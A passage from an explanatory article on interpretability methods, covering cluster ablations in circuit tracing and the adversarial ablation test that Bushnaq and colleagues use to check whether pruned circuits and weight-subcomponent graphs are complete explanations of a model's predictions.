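| "Dallas Texas" | Austin, 52.7%; Oklahoma, 22.1% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | Austin, 98.4% |

The second row fits the two-step account very well, because without the step from state to capital, the model answers with the state. The third row fits it less well. Removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster still leaves Austin with more than half the probability, so some information about Texas must reach the answer some other way.

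A question about California raises the same doubt. Removing the cluster "Los Angeles California" left the probability of Sacramento at 89.1%, compared with about 94% after the removal of most other clusters. The step from state to capital was again necessary, since removing "capital city first token" changed the answer to California. On a question about Georgia, the model usually answered "Georgia" instead of "Atlanta". Removing a cluster called "state name bias" made Atlanta the most likely answer, at 43.6%. ADAG's cluster names can therefore help find and fix an error, even though a cluster with a convincing name isn't always necessary for the answer.

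### Letting an adversary choose what to remove

Researchers usually test a circuit by removing everything else and checking that the model still gives the right output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a circuit can pass this test while leaving out most of the components the output depends on.

Suppose a network computes y = c + a − b, and on some input c is 1 and both a and b are 5. If we keep only c, the output is still 1, so a and b seem unnecessary. But if we remove only b, the output rises to 6. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that the output stay the same whichever combination of components outside the circuit is removed. Under this rule, a and b belong to the circuit.

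Their components are parts of the weights. They trained a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, then split each weight matrix in those layers into a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction to the output. Unlike transcoder features, the subcomponents and a small remainder add up to the model's actual weights. About 10,000 subcomponents are in use, and an average of 205 are needed for each token.

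For each token, every subcomponent gets an importance g between 0 and 1. A test multiplies the subcomponent by a number between g and 1, so one with importance 1 is always kept in full, while one with importance 0 can be kept, removed or partly kept. Trying every combination would take far too long, so Bushnaq and colleagues try random ones and also use an adversary, which follows the gradient to find the combination that damages the output most. To explain a particular prediction, they search for the smallest importance values that still preserve it.

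Their first example is the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The probabilities for two graphs of this prediction are:

| How they pruned the graph | Subcomponents | Others all removed | Adversary chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| without an adversary | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| with an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

In the graph with six subcomponents, one route carries the information that the princess is female to the position of "lost", and another detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. The graph also works for "The lady lost her crown." Its main parts are genuine, since removing the last subcomponent of the first route from the full model changes the top prediction to "his". The graph looks like a complete explanation, but it lacks the subcomponents that keep other routes from producing different words.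 Pruning with random removals doesn't solve this, since it gave a graph with 14 subcomponents that also fell below 0.0005 under the adversary.

The adversary accounts for only part of the difference in size between the two graphs, because Bushnaq and colleagues also penalised size more heavily for the small graph, with a weight of 1.0 compared with 0.09 for the large one. In their second example, where the model has to close the bracket in "< u , v >", the weights were closer, at 0.1 and 0.05, but the graphs still had 14 and 158 subcomponents.

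In the bracket example, removing the outputs of the first attention layer after layer 0, at the position of "v", lowered the full model's probability for the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model depends on them. When the researchers removed the same subcomponents from the large graph and switched off everything outside it, the probability stayed near 1, so this ordinary test wrongly classed them as dispensable. When the adversary chose what to switch off outside the graph, the probability fell to 0.021.

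Bushnaq and colleagues see another warning sign in small graphs that predict the right word more confidently than the full model. But their large graph for "her" is also more confident than the model, with a probability of 1.000. This is probably because both searches reward a high probability for the chosen word rather than a match with the model's own probability.

### How strong should the adversary be?

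Researchers also have to choose the adversary's strength, since the network doesn't determine it. The tests on the graphs used only four optimisation steps. For the decomposition as a whole, the KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps, but 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. An adversary with more steps would probably make the graph with 150 subcomponents fail too, and pruning against that adversary would produce a larger graph.

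Complete robustness is too strict a requirement, because a strong adversary can combine small amounts of noise from many unused parts until they change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfying answer, but suggest considering which removals people will actually want to perform and on which inputs. This fits the requirement that a causal claim specify its interventions. An engineer who plans to delete one component at a time needs less robustness than one who plans to delete thousands together.

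Even a robust graph doesn't explain everything about a prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues still use gradients for the edges, so a saturated attention head can make an edge too small. They also point out that nobody can compute the output from the graph alone. An edge measures how strongly one part affected another on this input, but not how the second part would respond if the first had a different value.

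As a practical test, they edited one subcomponent to make the model finish every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples was more effective and had fewer side effects. They chose this task because a few subcomponents seemed to handle it and nothing else, so the result shows that such edits can work, but not that they usually do.

### Several pathways for one behaviour

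Two different pathways can easily pass the same test, and then neither can be called *the* explanation. In the example network at (1, 1), suppose we can cut any of the six connections as long as y stays at exactly 1. Keeping only x1→h1 and h1→y is enough, because they give h1 = 1 and y = 1 with h2 cut off. Keeping only x2→h1 and h1→y also works. Removing either connection from either pathway would make it fail the test.

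Real models have the same problem on a larger scale. EAP-IG and relevance patching found neuron circuits that were about equally necessary but had few neurons in common. This is a serious objection to the claim that a trace reveals the network's reasoning, because a different search could have found different reasoning with equal success.

One reply is that the test was too weak. Cutting x1→h1 in the full network lowers y to 0, and so does cutting x2→h1. Each of the two pathways is right about its own connection and wrong about the other's. An adversary would expose both of them by restoring the missing connection to h1, which raises y to 2. The stricter test gives a single answer here, though it depends on what has to stay the same:

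| Output to preserve | Ordinary pruning | Pruning with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| y exactly 1 | x1→h1→y, or x2→h1→y | all six connections |
| y at least 1 | x1→h1→y, or x2→h1→y | the three connections through h1 |

So the stricter test settles the disagreement at a price. To preserve the exact output, the explanation has to include the entire network.

Bushnaq and colleagues use a more extreme case to argue that this drawback is worth accepting. Suppose a model's weights were split so that every training example had its own component, which produced the right output for that example and counted as unimportant for all others. Each explanation would consist of one component and reproduce the output perfectly, but the components would amount to a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. The adversary rules out this split, because switching on the components of other examples disrupts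 the output. Requiring explanations to withstand the adversary also lets researchers combine them. If one set of components explains one prompt and another set explains a second, the two sets together should still give the right output for both.

However, an adversary can't remove every ambiguity. If we remove whole inputs instead of single connections, x1 and x2 are each sufficient to keep y at 1, and restoring the other one doesn't change y, so the adversary can't rule out either explanation. When a network is redundant in this way, it is better to report all the sufficient sets, as ReX does. A backward trace produces one set of scores, so it can't show whether the inputs it marks were alternatives or had to act together.
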